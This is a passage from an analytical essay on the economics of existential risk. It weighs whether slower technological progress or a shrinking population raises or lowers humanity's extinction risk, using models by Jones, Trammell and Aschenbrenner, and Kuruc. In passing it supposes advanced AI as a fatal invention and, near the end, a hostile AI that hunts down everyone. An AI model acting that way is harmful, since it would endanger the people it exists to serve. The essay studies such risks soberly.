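riceissa also tried some numbers. Ord's estimates for the various human-made dangers add up to about 19% over the next hundred years. Leaving out AI, unforeseen dangers and some or all of the risk from engineered pandemics brings the total down to between 0.3% and 4%. Those figures describe very different worlds. At 0.3% a century, humanity has a 74% chance of lasting another 10,000 years. At 4% a century, the chance is under 2%.

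Trammell replied that Ord's total mostly reflects developments Ord expects later in the century, so it is weak evidence about today's hazard. Trammell guessed that only about a fifth of today's hazard comes from current research. The two answers are compatible. A halt now might avoid most of the risk Ord expects this century, because people would never reach the most dangerous technologies, but it would leave most of today's hazard in place for as long as it lasted. riceissa accepted that timing matters, and would worry more about a halt that came just after the invention of something dangerous.

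Halting only some technologies can also push people towards other dangers. *Safe Stasis Fallacy* gives the example of the movement against nuclear power. Its members did not campaign for coal, but demand for energy kept growing, so the world burned more coal.

### The urn

In 2019, Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. A white ball is a technology that greatly benefits people, and a black ball is one that "by default destroys the civilization that invents it". According to *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the idea, Bostrom set the threshold for devastation at 15% of the world's people dying, or world GDP falling by more than half for over a decade. Most people could survive a disaster of that size, so the chance of drawing a black ball is higher than the chance of an existential catastrophe.

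Suppose one new technology in a thousand would end humanity as soon as someone invented it. Humanity would have a 61% chance of surviving 500 inventions, whether they took fifty years or five hundred, so slowing down would not change the risk of reaching a given level of technology. Stopping after 100 inventions would raise the chance of survival to 90%.

If people never stop inventing and the share of inventions that cause catastrophe never falls, catastrophe is eventually certain at any pace, and slower invention only postpones it. If one invention in a thousand is catastrophic, humanity lasts about a thousand years on average at one invention a year, and about two thousand at one every two years.

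The urn fits transition risk less well than it first appears to, because an invention remains available after it is drawn. A cheap method of making deadly pathogens might do no harm for decades and then kill everyone. Most of its danger would be state risk, and later draws could include a vaccine, in which case drawing faster would shorten the wait for protection.

### Russian roulette

Jones had already asked in *Life and Growth* whether a society should keep inventing if nearly every new idea is beneficial but a tiny fraction could kill vast numbers of people. Jones called this a "Russian roulette" theory of growth. The paper opens with the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war at between one in three and even. Had that war killed much of the world's population, the inventions of the previous thirty years might have done more harm than good.

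In the simplest version of the model, from the 2010 draft, each generation chooses how much its consumption will grow. The probability of surviving is e^(−δg), where g is the growth it chooses and δ is the risk that comes with growth. The risk can apply to each person separately, as with asbestos, or to everyone at once.

The outcome depends on γ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If γ is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, each generation chooses to become five times as rich as the last. If we interpret the risk as existential, this choice carries a 33% chance of catastrophe, and every later generation makes the same choice until the catastrophe happens.

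If γ is 1 or more, growth slows and eventually stops. Jones gives the example of someone who already eats sushi for lunch, dinner and a midnight snack. Having it for breakfast too would add little, so another day of life is worth more to them than another meal. In the model, people stop taking risks for growth once they value a period of life at 1/δ times what they consume in it, or ten times if δ is 0.1. The hazard then falls to zero, and a society that has survived until then survives forever.

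This claim is much stronger than the claim that richer people will pay for safety measures. In the simple model, the only way to become safer is to give up growth. Jones warns that this model may be misleading, and in a fuller version adds a second kind of research, which saves lives. In that version, concern for safety might cut growth from 4% a year to 1%, but it never ends it.

### Does speed change the risk of each step?

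Both the urn and the roulette model assume that ten experiments in one year are exactly as dangerous as the same ten spread over a decade. Trammell and Aschenbrenner drop that assumption. In their model of transition risk, the hazard per year rises with the speed of progress, v, raised to a power called ζ (zeta). The time needed to cross a given stretch of technology is proportional to 1/v. The risk of crossing the whole stretch is therefore proportional to:

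v^ζ × 1/v = v^(ζ−1)

Doubling the speed multiplies the risk of the stretch by 2^(ζ−1). This factor is about 0.7 if ζ is 0.5, 1 if ζ is 1, and 2 if ζ is 2. The table applies the rule to a stretch that adds 0.1 to cumulative risk at normal speed. A ζ of zero represents pure state risk.

| ζ | Chance of catastrophe at half speed | At normal speed | At double speed | If progress halts beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
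| 0 | 18% | 9.5% | 4.9% | Certain eventually |
| 0.5 | 13% | 9.5% | 6.8% | 0 |
| 1 | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% | 0 |
| 2 | 4.9% | 9.5% | 18% | 0 |

ζ could plausibly be above 1, because regulators who can examine ten new techniques a year may miss something when forty arrive, and inventions that are harmless separately may be dangerous together. It could be below 1 if a technique is risky only until the next discovery corrects its flaws, since faster progress shortens the risky period. Nobody seems to have measured ζ, and it probably differs between fields.

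Gan's model of an AI company effectively sets ζ at 1 for the danger of training stronger systems. That danger depends on how far the company advances, not on how long it takes. Slowing down therefore leaves the danger of training unchanged and adds months of exposure to systems already in use. In this model, a pause makes the later advance safer only if people use the time to learn how to protect themselves.

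The last column of the table shows why stopping and slowing can have opposite effects. If ζ is 0.5, crossing the stretch at a hundredth of normal speed raises the chance of catastrophe from 9.5% to 63%, but never crossing it removes that risk completely. People who advance slowly still make every invention eventually, including the later ones that stopping would prevent.

If all the danger came from making inventions, and research still required people, permanent population decline would protect humanity much as a halt in technological progress would. Technology would approach a ceiling, and nobody would ever make the inventions above it. A small but steady population would eventually make all the inventions, so its slower progress would not protect humanity.

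In the same model, if transition risk has risen while technology has long grown at a roughly constant percentage rate, faster growth can't explain the increase, so each percentage point of progress must have become more dangerous than the last. Nuclear physics and genetic engineering make that plausible, but the trend depends on particular inventions, and the next few could reverse it.

### How safety policy changes the rule

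The rule so far leaves out any response from society. If experiments come faster and each year becomes more dangerous, the planner has a reason to spend more on safety in that year. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that, once the planner is already buying safety, a brief acceleration lowers total risk as long as:

ζ < 1 + β/(γ − 1)

Here β measures how strongly the hazard falls when society gives up consumption. With the earlier settings of β = 2 and γ = 1.5, ζ has to be below 5. If γ is 2 instead, ζ has to be below 3.

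Suppose ζ is 2 and the speed of progress briefly doubles. Without a policy response, the risk from that stretch of progress doubles too. With a policy response, and the same β and γ, the risk in the model falls by about a third instead. But this requires people to cut their consumption by 43% while progress is faster. A government that hesitated to impose such a cut would lose much of the benefit.

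The limit falls as γ rises, even though a high γ makes rich people care more about safety. When γ is high, consumption becomes very valuable again as soon as people give some up. The planner therefore cuts consumption only slightly more when progress speeds up, and the additional danger remains.

The condition also applies only after the planner has started spending on safety. Before then, ζ has to be below 1, as it would without any policy. In the earlier simulation, safety spending does not begin until 2049, so with a ζ of 2, an acceleration today would increase the danger. The result covers only brief accelerations, too. In this model, a longer one can also raise or lower how much the future is worth protecting.

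Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out another weakness in their equation, which makes it cheaper to protect people from several experiments at once than from the same experiments in turn. Suppose β is close to 1 and the planner wants to halve the risk from two experiments. People have to halve their consumption twice if the experiments happen one after the other, but only once if they happen together. This is reasonable for wastewater monitoring, which can detect an outbreak from any number of laboratories, but wrong for protective equipment that each laboratory has to buy for itself. They conclude that the effect of acceleration on transition risk is ambiguous, with or without good policy.

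### The safest speed

In reality, people face both kinds of risk at once. A simple illustration, which leaves out any change in policy, gives existing technologies a state risk of s per year and new experiments a risk of kv² per year. The second term uses a ζ of 2, and k sets its size. Dividing by speed gives the risk for each unit of progress:

s/v + kv

Faster progress shrinks the first term and increases the second. The two terms always multiply to the same number, sk, so their sum is smallest when they are equal. That happens at:

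v = √(s/k)

The next table sets today's speed and today's risk per unit of progress to 1. The first of the three mixtures matches Trammell's guess about the present hazard, and the other two are invented.

| Speed compared with today | 80% state risk, 20% transition risk | Half of each | 20% state risk, 80% transition risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 3.25 | 2.13 | 1.00 |
| Half | 1.70 | 1.25 | 0.80 |
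| Same | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Double | 0.80 | 1.25 | 1.70 |
| Four times | 1.00 | 2.13 | 3.25 |

On Trammell's guess, the safest speed is twice today's, and halving today's speed would raise the risk of each step by 70%. If four fifths of the hazard instead comes from new experiments, the safest speed is half of today's. Slowing to a quarter of today's speed would erase the whole gain in safety, because people would be exposed to existing dangers for much longer.

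riceissa's upper figure, 4% out of 19%, would give roughly the last mixture if everything a halt avoids were transition risk. The lower figure would put the safest speed at about an eighth of today's. But that reading overstates the case for slowing down, because a halt also avoids the state risk of technologies that people have not invented yet. A world without engineered pathogens is spared both the first experiment and the centuries of living with the technique.

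The safest speed also depends on ζ. With Trammell's mixture, it is four times today's speed if ζ is 1.5, but only about a quarter faster than today's if ζ is 3. If ζ is 1 or less, going faster is always safer, so there is no safest speed.

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's December 2025 revision, the safest growth rate can also be finite if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experiments. They write of this rate that "as long as there is any state risk at all, it remains positive" (quoted by 2PM).

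A positive rate could still be far below the present one. The last column of the table requires only a ζ of 2 and a world in which new experiments are more dangerous than existing weapons. Neither condition is exotic, yet 2PM concludes that slower progress is safer only under "extremely narrow conditions". Whether today's speed is too high or too low depends on s, k and ζ, whose values nobody knows.

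### How much risk is faster growth worth?

People might also accept some extra danger because growth makes them better off. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks when society should keep developing AI rapidly and when it should stop. The working-paper version, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), begins with a hypothetical AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of extinction each year it is used.

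Jones values a year of life in the United States at about six times a year's consumption. Another year of using AI then raises consumption by 10% but carries a 1% chance of losing that value, an expected loss of 6% of a year's consumption. The gain exceeds the loss until people become rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their consumption. If the risk is 2% a year, the expected loss is 12% from the start, and society should not use the AI at all.

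How long people should run the AI depends on γ. If γ is 1, they should run it for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk. The same formula with a γ of 1.5 gives about eight years and an 8% risk. Jones describes the 1% and 2% hazards as "completely made up", so how much the answer changes with γ is more informative than any single figure.

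Poorer people have more to gain from the same gamble. With a γ of 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at only two and a half times their own annual consumption. Even at a risk of 2% a year, that person would want to use the AI and the average American would not, a disagreement that a model with a single planner doesn't show.

Jones then considers a one-time risk that people take when they first switch the AI on. Without the AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live for 100 years on average. The table gives the highest risk of extinction worth taking under different assumptions about what success would bring. All the rows come from Jones except the one for a γ of 1.5, which was calculated with the same formula.

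| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and lives twice as long | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 34% | 17% | 38% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

Infinite consumption adds little welfare when γ is 2. People today already enjoy six sevenths of the most welfare that consumption could give them. Once Jones discounts later years, ordinary growth will deliver half of the remaining seventh. The AI can add only the other half, or about 7% of the total. At a γ of 1 or less, welfare has no upper limit, so any chance of infinite consumption justifies any risk short of certain extinction, a conclusion Jones finds unappealing.

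Longer lives change the answer because this limit does not apply to them. In the model, the AI halves the yearly risk of dying from ordinary causes, from 1% to 0.5%. People can compare that reduction directly with the risk of dying in a catastrophe, since both affect their chance of survival. With a γ of 2 and 10% growth, the acceptable risk rises from 4.9% to 29%.

Greater concern for later generations makes people accept less risk if AI brings only wealth, but more if it also doubles lifespans. With a γ of 2 and infinite consumption, the acceptable risk in the first case falls from 7.1% to 3.1% when Jones lowers the discount rate by about one and a half percentage points. In the second case, it rises from 30% to 91%.

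The 91% figure depends on how Jones counts people. The birth rate stays the same while fewer people die, so the population grows faster forever, and the planner values all the additional lives. In Jones's second example, which has no endless growth, the same number of people are born each year and each lives twice as long, so the population eventually doubles. A planner who adds up everyone's welfare would accept up to a 50% risk of extinction in exchange. Someone who mainly wants humanity to continue would reject that risk.

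The model also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, which Jones acknowledges is questionable. Each individual faces the same risk in both cases, but people who agree with Parfit that extinction is far worse would set lower limits than those in the table.

In the model, a world without AI also faces no existential risk, so turning the technology down is safe. If that world instead faced a 0.1% risk each year, which a successful AI would remove, the acceptable risk for 10% growth would rise from 4.9% to 9.6% when γ is 2, and from 1.9% to 6.6% when γ is 3. These limits are for a planner who discounts the future. Someone who cared only about humanity's chance of surviving forever would accept far more risk. If the yearly risk stayed at 0.1% forever without AI, that chance would be zero, so even an AI with a 90% risk of causing immediate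 extinction would improve it, provided that success ended the danger.

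## Does a smaller population raise the risk or only slow history down?

A shrinking population differs from other causes of slow growth because it changes the number of people as well as the pace of technology. Fewer people make fewer discoveries each year and may run fewer dangerous laboratories, but they also have less money for protection. Two models that include these effects give different results. In the 2019 draft that grew into Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner model, a lasting increase in population helps humanity get through the time of perils. In the simplest version of Kuruc's model, a smaller population only means that the same people live the same lives at later dates.

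### More people bring more danger and more safety

Aschenbrenner, who wrote the 2019 draft alone, divides people into workers and scientists, and each group between a consumption sector and a safety sector. Workers produce goods using existing ideas, while scientists look for new ideas in their own sector. As in other semi-endogenous models, lasting exponential growth requires a growing population.

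Aschenbrenner bases the hazard on society's total output of consumption goods and safety measures, because the climate responds to everyone's emissions together, and the severity of a nuclear winter would depend on how many warheads exist, whatever the number per person. Rewriting the draft's equation in terms of output per person shows what population does:

δ = δ̄·N^(ε−β)·c^ε·h^(−β)

N is the population, c is consumption per person and h is safety output per person. ε again measures how strongly consumption raises the hazard, and β measures how strongly safety output reduces it. Aschenbrenner calls ε − β the scale effect. If it is positive, a larger population faces more danger even when consumption and safety output per person stay the same.

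Aschenbrenner thinks the scale effect is probably above zero. Over the past century, the world economy and the hazard both grew many times over, although the share of output spent on safety seems to have risen from almost nothing. If safety output reduced the hazard more strongly than consumption raised it, the world should have become safer. But nobody has good data on safety spending, and the trend isn't enough to work out how large the scale effect is.

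For the simulation, Aschenbrenner sets ε at 0.4 and β at 0.3 as an illustration. Doubling the population then multiplies the hazard by 1.32 through extra consumption and by 0.81 through extra safety output, so the hazard rises by only 7%. But if a fixed share of people worked on safety, endless growth would push the hazard up without limit. The planner prevents this by moving a larger share of people into safety work as everyone gets richer, provided that γ is above 1. With the population growing by 1% a year and a hazard of 0.1% today, humanity has a 19.3% chance of surviving forever in the simulation.

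Aschenbrenner then raises population growth in the model to 2% a year for thirty years. The chance of surviving forever rises to 20.8%, because people become rich enough to care about safety sooner. But the hazard also climbs faster, and people who watched it for centuries could conclude that the baby boom had been a mistake.

A temporary population boom has the opposite effect. If the population grows by 2% a year for forty years and then stays flat for another forty, it ends up the same size as it would have been anyway. People live through a more dangerous period without any lasting gain in wealth, and the chance of survival falls by 0.17 percentage points. A temporary dip followed by a full recovery would make humanity slightly safer. In this model, low birth rates add to total risk only if the population never catches up.

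### When no policy is enough

Growth can't always rescue people in Aschenbrenner's model. Each 1% of population growth directly raises the hazard by (ε − β)%. It also eventually raises output per person by R%, because more people find more ideas. If nearly everyone works on safety, that extra output lowers the hazard by βR%. Catastrophe is certain when the danger grows faster than the protection:

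(ε − β)/β > R

Aschenbrenner cites estimates of R between 1/2 and 2, and suspects that the lower end is more realistic because ideas have become much harder to find. In the simulation the left side is 1/3, so the margin is small. If R is 1/2, raising ε from 0.4 to just over 0.45 makes catastrophe inevitable, because society could contain the hazard only by cutting consumption until life was no longer worth living.

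Halting population growth would bring only temporary relief. Aschenbrenner writes that safety technology would then stop improving and the hazard would stay high until a catastrophe happened. Strictly, a constant population would keep making discoveries. But with the simulation's β, the hazard would fall more slowly than 1/t even if nearly everyone worked on safety, so a catastrophe would still eventually happen. The same is true in the more hopeful case Aschenbrenner simulates, where survival depends on the population growing forever.

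The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is a poor measure of success if humanity disappears without one. Suppose that technology has reached its ceiling, the hazard is 0.1% a year and the population falls by 1% a year forever. Because the hazard is proportional to N^0.1, it then falls by 0.1% a year, and its total over all time is 1. The formula therefore gives humanity a 37% chance of never suffering a catastrophe. But at that rate of decline, a population of 10 billion would be down to two people after about 2,200 years.

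### The same lives at later dates

Kuruc instead counts the people who live during the delay. In 1968, the economist Edmund Phelps wrote that he would not want to halve the populations of the past for fear of losing Mozart. Kuruc replies that halving them would delay the birth of someone as gifted as Mozart, but would also halve the number of people living in each year of the wait, so on average the same number of people would live without the music.

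*Population Flows and the Speed of History* (Kuruc 2023) gives the example of an invention that arrives after people have lived 100,000 person-years. A population of 100 takes 1,000 years to reach it, and a population of 500 takes 200. The larger population gets the invention 800 years earlier, but this doesn't improve anybody's life, because in both cases people live 100,000 person-years without it and everyone born afterwards has it.

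The argument is less obvious when lives overlap. Kuruc imagines 20 billion people who each live for 100 years, and an invention that takes a trillion person-years to develop. If 10 billion live in one century and 10 billion in the next, the invention arrives just as the first group dies, so half of all people never have it and the rest have it all their lives. If all 20 billion live at once, it arrives after 50 years, and everyone has it for half their life. The total time that people spend with the invention is the same in both cases, but it is shared more equally when everyone lives at once.

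This helps explain why a larger population seems so clearly better to people alive now. If others have more children, more discoveries arrive within our lifetimes. But someone who would otherwise have lived after those discoveries then lives before them.

Kuruc finds that a larger population does not change the share of people who choose research. The larger market makes a patent more valuable, but it also raises the wages a researcher could earn elsewhere. A growing population, however, can raise the share, because a patent earns money from future customers. By the same logic, a shrinking population might do less research per person as well as less in total, which weakens the claim that a smaller population only delays the same events.

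Someone who simply prefers good things to happen sooner still has a reason to want a larger population. For someone without that preference, the number of people who will ever live is what matters.

### What brings history to an end?

Kuruc extends the small example by supposing an asteroid kills everyone in year 500. By then, the population of 100 has lived 50,000 person-years without reaching the invention, while the population of 500 has lived 250,000, most of them with the invention. A smaller population therefore means fewer lives and lower living standards.

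Now suppose there is no asteroid, but the invention itself kills everyone. Both populations live 100,000 person-years and then die out, one after 1,000 years and the other after 200. The result is similar if the invention instead lets any individual destroy the world, with a 1 in 100,000 chance per person-year that someone does. Either population can then expect about another 100,000 person-years after the invention.

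Toby Ord finds that the value of progress in general depends on the same question. In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), he considers what would happen if technology, institutions, morals and everything else that shapes the quality of life moved ahead by one year. If humanity ends on a fixed date, people lose a year at today's quality of life and gain a year at the final quality. If the end also comes a year sooner, they lose the year at today's quality and gain nothing. Ord compares this to skipping an early song on an album that keeps getting better, so that the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one song fewer.

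If a year today is worth 1 and the final year would be worth 10, advancing progress by a year gains 9 when the end date is fixed and loses 1 when it isn't. Ord takes no position on which case is more likely, and stresses that the argument doesn't show that progress is bad. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* also treats extinction as the main question about speeding up science, but puts the chance that faster science is good for people above 90%.

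The loss in Ord's example can become a gain if leaping ahead also spares people a year of state risk. With a hazard of 0.1% a year, the leap removes a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing the whole future. Removing that chance is worth losing a year of present life if the future is worth more than a thousand such years. Ord's simple version has humanity reach the same end whatever happens on the way, so his pessimistic case is compatible with the argument for hurrying through the time of perils.

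Adding people also differs from making each person's research faster. Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* represents the value of the future as the area under a curve of humanity's value at each moment. If each additional good life counts equally, doubling the population doubles the curve's height. If a fatal invention arrives after a set number of person-years, doubling the population also halves the curve's length, so the area stays the same. Better research methods would bring the same invention sooner without adding people, so fewer people would live before it.

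### Six possible endings

Kuruc compares a larger and a smaller population under six assumptions about extinction. The table gives the results for the smaller population when research output is proportional to the number of researchers and nobody forgets what others have discovered.

| What ends humanity | Example | Number of people who ever live | Average living standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event unrelated to people | An asteroid | Fewer | Lower |
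| A certain level of technology | Advanced AI | The same | The same |
| A risk attached to each person-year | A rogue individual | The same | The same |
| A hazard that technology reduces | Climate change, reduced by carbon capture | Fewer | Lower |
| Too many people alive at once | Ecological collapse | Unclear | Unclear |
| Birth rates that stay below replacement | A population that dwindles away | Fewer | Lower |

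The case in which technology reduces the hazard also covers societies that spend more on safety as they get richer. Kuruc cites Jones and the planner model as examples, and agrees that a smaller population would result in lost lives if they are right. The result depends on which danger people face, and a population could face several.

When birth rates stay below replacement, the decline itself is the danger. Kuruc points out that a population shrinking at a constant rate can expect as many future lives as a steady population whose yearly risk of extinction equals that rate. For example, a steady population of 10 billion with a 1% yearly risk of extinction can expect a trillion person-years, and so can a population that starts at 10 billion and shrinks by 1% a year.

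Permanent population decline greatly reduces the expected number of future lives, even if it makes no catastrophe more likely. At a constant existential risk of 0.1% a year, a population that stays at 10 billion has an expected future of 10 trillion person-years. If it instead shrinks by 1% a year, the expected total is about 0.9 trillion.

Kuruc argues that Jones's Empty Planet should worry people more because the population disappears than because growth ends, since progress stops only when nobody is left to make discoveries or benefit from them. This is true if progress is measured per person-year. But a danger that people face each year continues as the population shrinks, and most of the remaining progress would come in the first century or two.

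### Duplicated research and lost knowledge

Kuruc assumes in one simulation that research output rises only with the number of researchers to the power of 0.75, because some work is duplicated. Half as many researchers would then produce about 59% as much each year, which is 19% more per person-year. With the earlier value of 3 for how quickly ideas get harder to find, the smaller population would eventually have technology about 6% more advanced after the same number of person-years. Slower population growth would then make individual lives slightly better, contrary to the usual view.

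Collaboration has the opposite effect, because researchers can achieve more together than they would in separate centuries. Kuruc knows of no strong evidence on which effect is larger today, but suggests that collaboration matters more in small populations and duplication in large ones. If so, losing the first few billion people might harm research relatively little, and later losses might harm it far more.

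People can also lose knowledge. A skill that nobody practises may disappear before the people who need it are born, and a small population takes longer to produce those people. With the same allowance for duplication, a larger population makes each person worse off if knowledge decays by 0.1% a year (about a tenth of existing knowledge in a century), but better off if it decays by 0.3% (about a quarter). Nobody has measured the true rate well enough to distinguish between the two. Geruso and Spears, in *With a Whimper*, suggest that better information technology might preserve enough knowledge to make up for a smaller population, but they don't assume it will.

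If a fatal invention lies ahead, these effects change how many people live before it arrives. With duplication, a population half the size would reach the invention after 16% fewer person-years, because each person contributes more towards it. If collaboration or lost knowledge matters more, the smaller population makes less progress per person-year, so more people live before the invention kills everyone.

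If the danger comes from rogue individuals, duplication of research leaves the number of lives unchanged and raises the smaller population's living standards. It could also improve the chance of survival if a sufficiently advanced technology would stop such individuals. The smaller population would need fewer person-years to develop that technology, so fewer potential attackers would live before it arrived.

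### Does yearly risk rise in proportion to population?

Both models imply that a smaller population spends longer at each level of technology. They disagree about how dangerous each of those years is. Suppose that the yearly risk at a given level of technology is proportional to N^e, and that research is proportional to N. As in the earlier calculation for speed, multiplying the yearly risk by the time needed to cross a stretch of technology gives the total risk, which is proportional to:

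N^e × 1/N = N^(e−1)

In Kuruc's neutral cases, e is 1. Half as many people take twice as long to make the same progress, but each year is half as dangerous, so the total risk doesn't change. In Aschenbrenner's simulation, e is the scale effect of 0.1. Halving the population lowers the yearly risk by only 7%, so the risk over twice as many years adds up to 1.87 times the original total.

The next table applies the formula to a dangerous period that the full population has an 18% chance of not surviving. The last column uses Kuruc's result that, if the yearly risk never ends, the expected number of future person-years is the population divided by that risk.

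| e | Yearly risk with half as many people | Chance of catastrophe during the stretch | Expected person-years if the danger never ends, compared with the full population |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 41% higher | 43% | 35% |
| 0 | The same | 33% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 7% lower | 31% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 29% lower | 25% | 71% |
| 1 | 50% lower | 18% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 65% lower | 13% | 141% |

A smaller population adds to total risk whenever e is below 1. If people researching at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, as in the example above, the threshold is 0.75 instead, because half as many people then need less than twice as long to make the same progress.

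Kuruc thinks the neutral cases are likely, partly because forecasters attribute more than 99% of the extinction risk this century to humans. But human-made dangers need not grow in proportion to the number of humans. A world with half as many people could have the same nuclear-armed governments and warheads, and roughly the same yearly chance of war. For that danger, e would be close to zero. Kuruc's six cases include no human-made state risk of this kind. The closest match is the asteroid case, in which a smaller population clearly means fewer lives overall.

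A danger from rogue individuals fits an e of 1 much better, because half as many people would probably include half as many who wanted to destroy the world. The transition risk from research done by people also fits better, since half as many researchers would attempt roughly half as many dangerous experiments each year. If AI systems did the research, a fatal invention would arrive on about the same date whatever the size of the population. A smaller population would then be no more likely to die out, but fewer people would live before any extinction.

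For ecological damage, e could be above 1, because total emissions rise with population and an ecosystem may collapse suddenly once people have damaged it enough. Kuruc notes that being close to such a collapse would justify a smaller population only if the yearly risk fell by a larger percentage than the population did. Little is known about whether it would.

Aschenbrenner's value of 0.1 is no better supported by evidence, since almost any positive scale effect would fit the trends of the past century. Setting it to 1 in Aschenbrenner's model would make catastrophe inevitable in a world whose population kept growing, unless β were above a threshold between 0.5 and 2, depending on R. The simulation's β is only 0.3. The planner in Aschenbrenner's model could therefore be unable to prevent catastrophe in a world where population size makes no difference in Kuruc's model.

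### Are small populations easier to destroy?

The yearly risk might even rise as the population falls, which would make e negative. A reader of Thorstad's paper on the time of perils objected to its assumption of a constant yearly risk because 100 people would be much easier to wipe out than a million.

Geruso and Spears argue that a smaller population would be less able to pay for protection. Deflecting an asteroid costs the same whether the world has 10 billion people or 10 million. If people are equally rich in both cases, a 0.1% tax on 10 billion people raises twice as much as a 50% tax on 10 million. Much of the cost of developing a vaccine or watching for new diseases is also fixed, so the argument applies to some human-made dangers too. A smaller economy would also support fewer specialists, and Geruso and Spears doubt that a much smaller world could have produced a new type of vaccine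 in time for COVID-19.

They set aside dangers that become more or less likely when more people are alive. In Aschenbrenner's equation, this means they count the safety that a larger population produces but leave out the danger its consumption creates. With the simulation's values, halving the population raises the hazard by 23% through lost safety output and lowers it by 24% through reduced consumption. Multiplied together, the two effects lower the hazard by 7%. The fixed costs of protection are a good reason to doubt that e is as high as 1, but not to conclude that it is below zero.

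The population would not become tiny soon either. If women everywhere had 1.66 children on average, as in the United States in 2020, births would fall from about 140 million a year to 10 million by around 2445. Geruso and Spears use 10 million births a year as an admittedly arbitrary sign of danger. If people lived more than 80 years on average, there would still be at least 800 million people, about as many as in 1750. At the same birth rate, the population would take roughly another six centuries to fall to 10 million.

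Population size matters most in a disaster that kills nearly everyone. If one person in ten thousand survived, a world of 10 billion would have a million survivors, a world of 800 million would have 80,000, and a world of 10 million would have 1,000. A million people could probably rebuild, while 1,000 scattered across several continents might not. But a larger population gives no protection against a disaster that leaves no survivors, such as a hostile AI that hunted down everyone.

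### A neutral best guess

Kuruc concludes that the single most likely possibility is that population size only speeds up or slows down history, but also that larger populations probably raise the expected number of people who will ever live. These conclusions are compatible because the first possibility is not certain, and in most of the other cases fewer people ever live if the population is smaller.

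Suppose there is a 60% chance that halving the population has no effect on the number of future lives, a 30% chance that it halves that number, and a 10% chance that it raises it by 41%. If all three cases start from the same number of lives, halving the population reduces the expected number by about 11%. Kuruc gives no probabilities, so these are invented.

Kuruc's ranking of the cases has also changed. *Population Growth, Ideas and the Speed of History* (Kuruc, 2024), a version from June, calls extinction caused by rogue individuals the least plausible case. By November, Kuruc listed it with the fatal invention as one of the two likeliest. The conclusion stayed the same because both cases are neutral under the basic assumptions, but the change shows how little evidence there is for ranking the cases.

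In the 2023 slides, Kuruc values additional people by multiplying the value of the last life humanity will live by the chance that humanity's end comes from a cause unaffected by population. The superforecasters estimated that natural causes account for only about 0.4% of extinction risk this century. If only those causes count and the proportion never changes, 1,000 extra person-years now would add about four to the total that humanity ever lives. If nuclear arsenals and other dangers that accumulate by the year make up half the risk, the same 1,000 would add about 500.

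## When does slower progress buy time for caution?

Slower progress makes people safer if their protection grows with time rather than with technology or wealth. Trust between rival governments may grow this way. Eighteen years passed between the first atomic test in 1945 and the first treaty limiting such tests. If weapons had improved more slowly while diplomats worked, the danger during that time would have been smaller.

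Suppose people will learn to engineer deadly pathogens in ten years, creating a hazard of 0.5% a year until they have a defence. If the defence is a new kind of vaccine that is twenty years away, the danger lasts ten years and adds 0.05 to the cumulative hazard. If all technology advances at half speed, the danger lasts from year 20 to year 40 and adds 0.1. But if the defence is a system of inspections that takes twenty years to negotiate however fast the economy grows, halving the speed of technology removes the danger, because the inspections start when the danger would have.

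### Safeguards that improve with the calendar

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example of safeguards that improve with time alone, mentioned earlier, shows how far this reasoning can go. The hazard is

δ = A·(1 + t)^(−2)

where A is the level of technology and t is time. If technology grows like (1 + t)^k, the cumulative hazard is

X = ∫ (1 + t)^(k−2) dt = 1/(1 − k)

as long as k is below 1. With k at 0.5, X is 2 and the chance of surviving forever is e^(−2), or 13.5%. With k at 1.5, X is infinite and the chance is zero. The 13.5% depends on the starting hazard, which the example sets very high, at 1 per unit of time. The zero would be the same from any starting hazard.

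Faster growth is worse at every date here, whereas in the earlier example with three stages of technology it looked worse for a century and then proved safer. The chance of surviving the first unit of time is 56% with slow growth and 44% with fast growth. The chance of surviving ten units is 25% with slow growth and 1% with fast growth.

Humanity survives in this example only if growth fades, because technology that grows by any steady percentage, even 0.1% a year, eventually outpaces safeguards that improve with the square of time. In semi-endogenous models, growth fades when the population stops growing. With the earlier value of 3 for how quickly ideas get harder to find, a constant population gives a k of one third and a 22% chance of surviving forever. If technology stops altogether, the chance is 37%. Survival would therefore depend on an end to population growth, and stagnation, which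 made catastrophe certain in the basic model, would be the safest path.

This result depends on very large improvements in safeguards, which must become 100 times as effective after nine units of time and 10,000 times as effective after 99. It also assumes that technology does nothing to improve safety. The next table, calculated for this comparison, divides the hazard by A^b, where b measures how strongly technology improves safety. Safeguards still improve over time as before.

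| b | Chance of survival if technology stops | If it grows like (1 + t)^0.5 | If it grows like (1 + t)^1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 13.5% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 37% | 26% | 2% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 37% |
| 1.5 | 37% | 45% | 56% |

Faster growth is safer in the last row even though time alone still brings a great deal of safety. The case for slowing everything down therefore holds only if some protection comes with time alone and technology brings more danger than protection in the meantime.

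### Research that cannot be hurried

Some research may also need time more than it needs people. In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, the AI risk theorist Yudkowsky (2013) applied this idea to AI. FAI is "friendly AI", a very capable AI whose goals are good for people. Yudkowsky expected the future to depend on whether researchers worked out how to build one before others built an unfriendly one.

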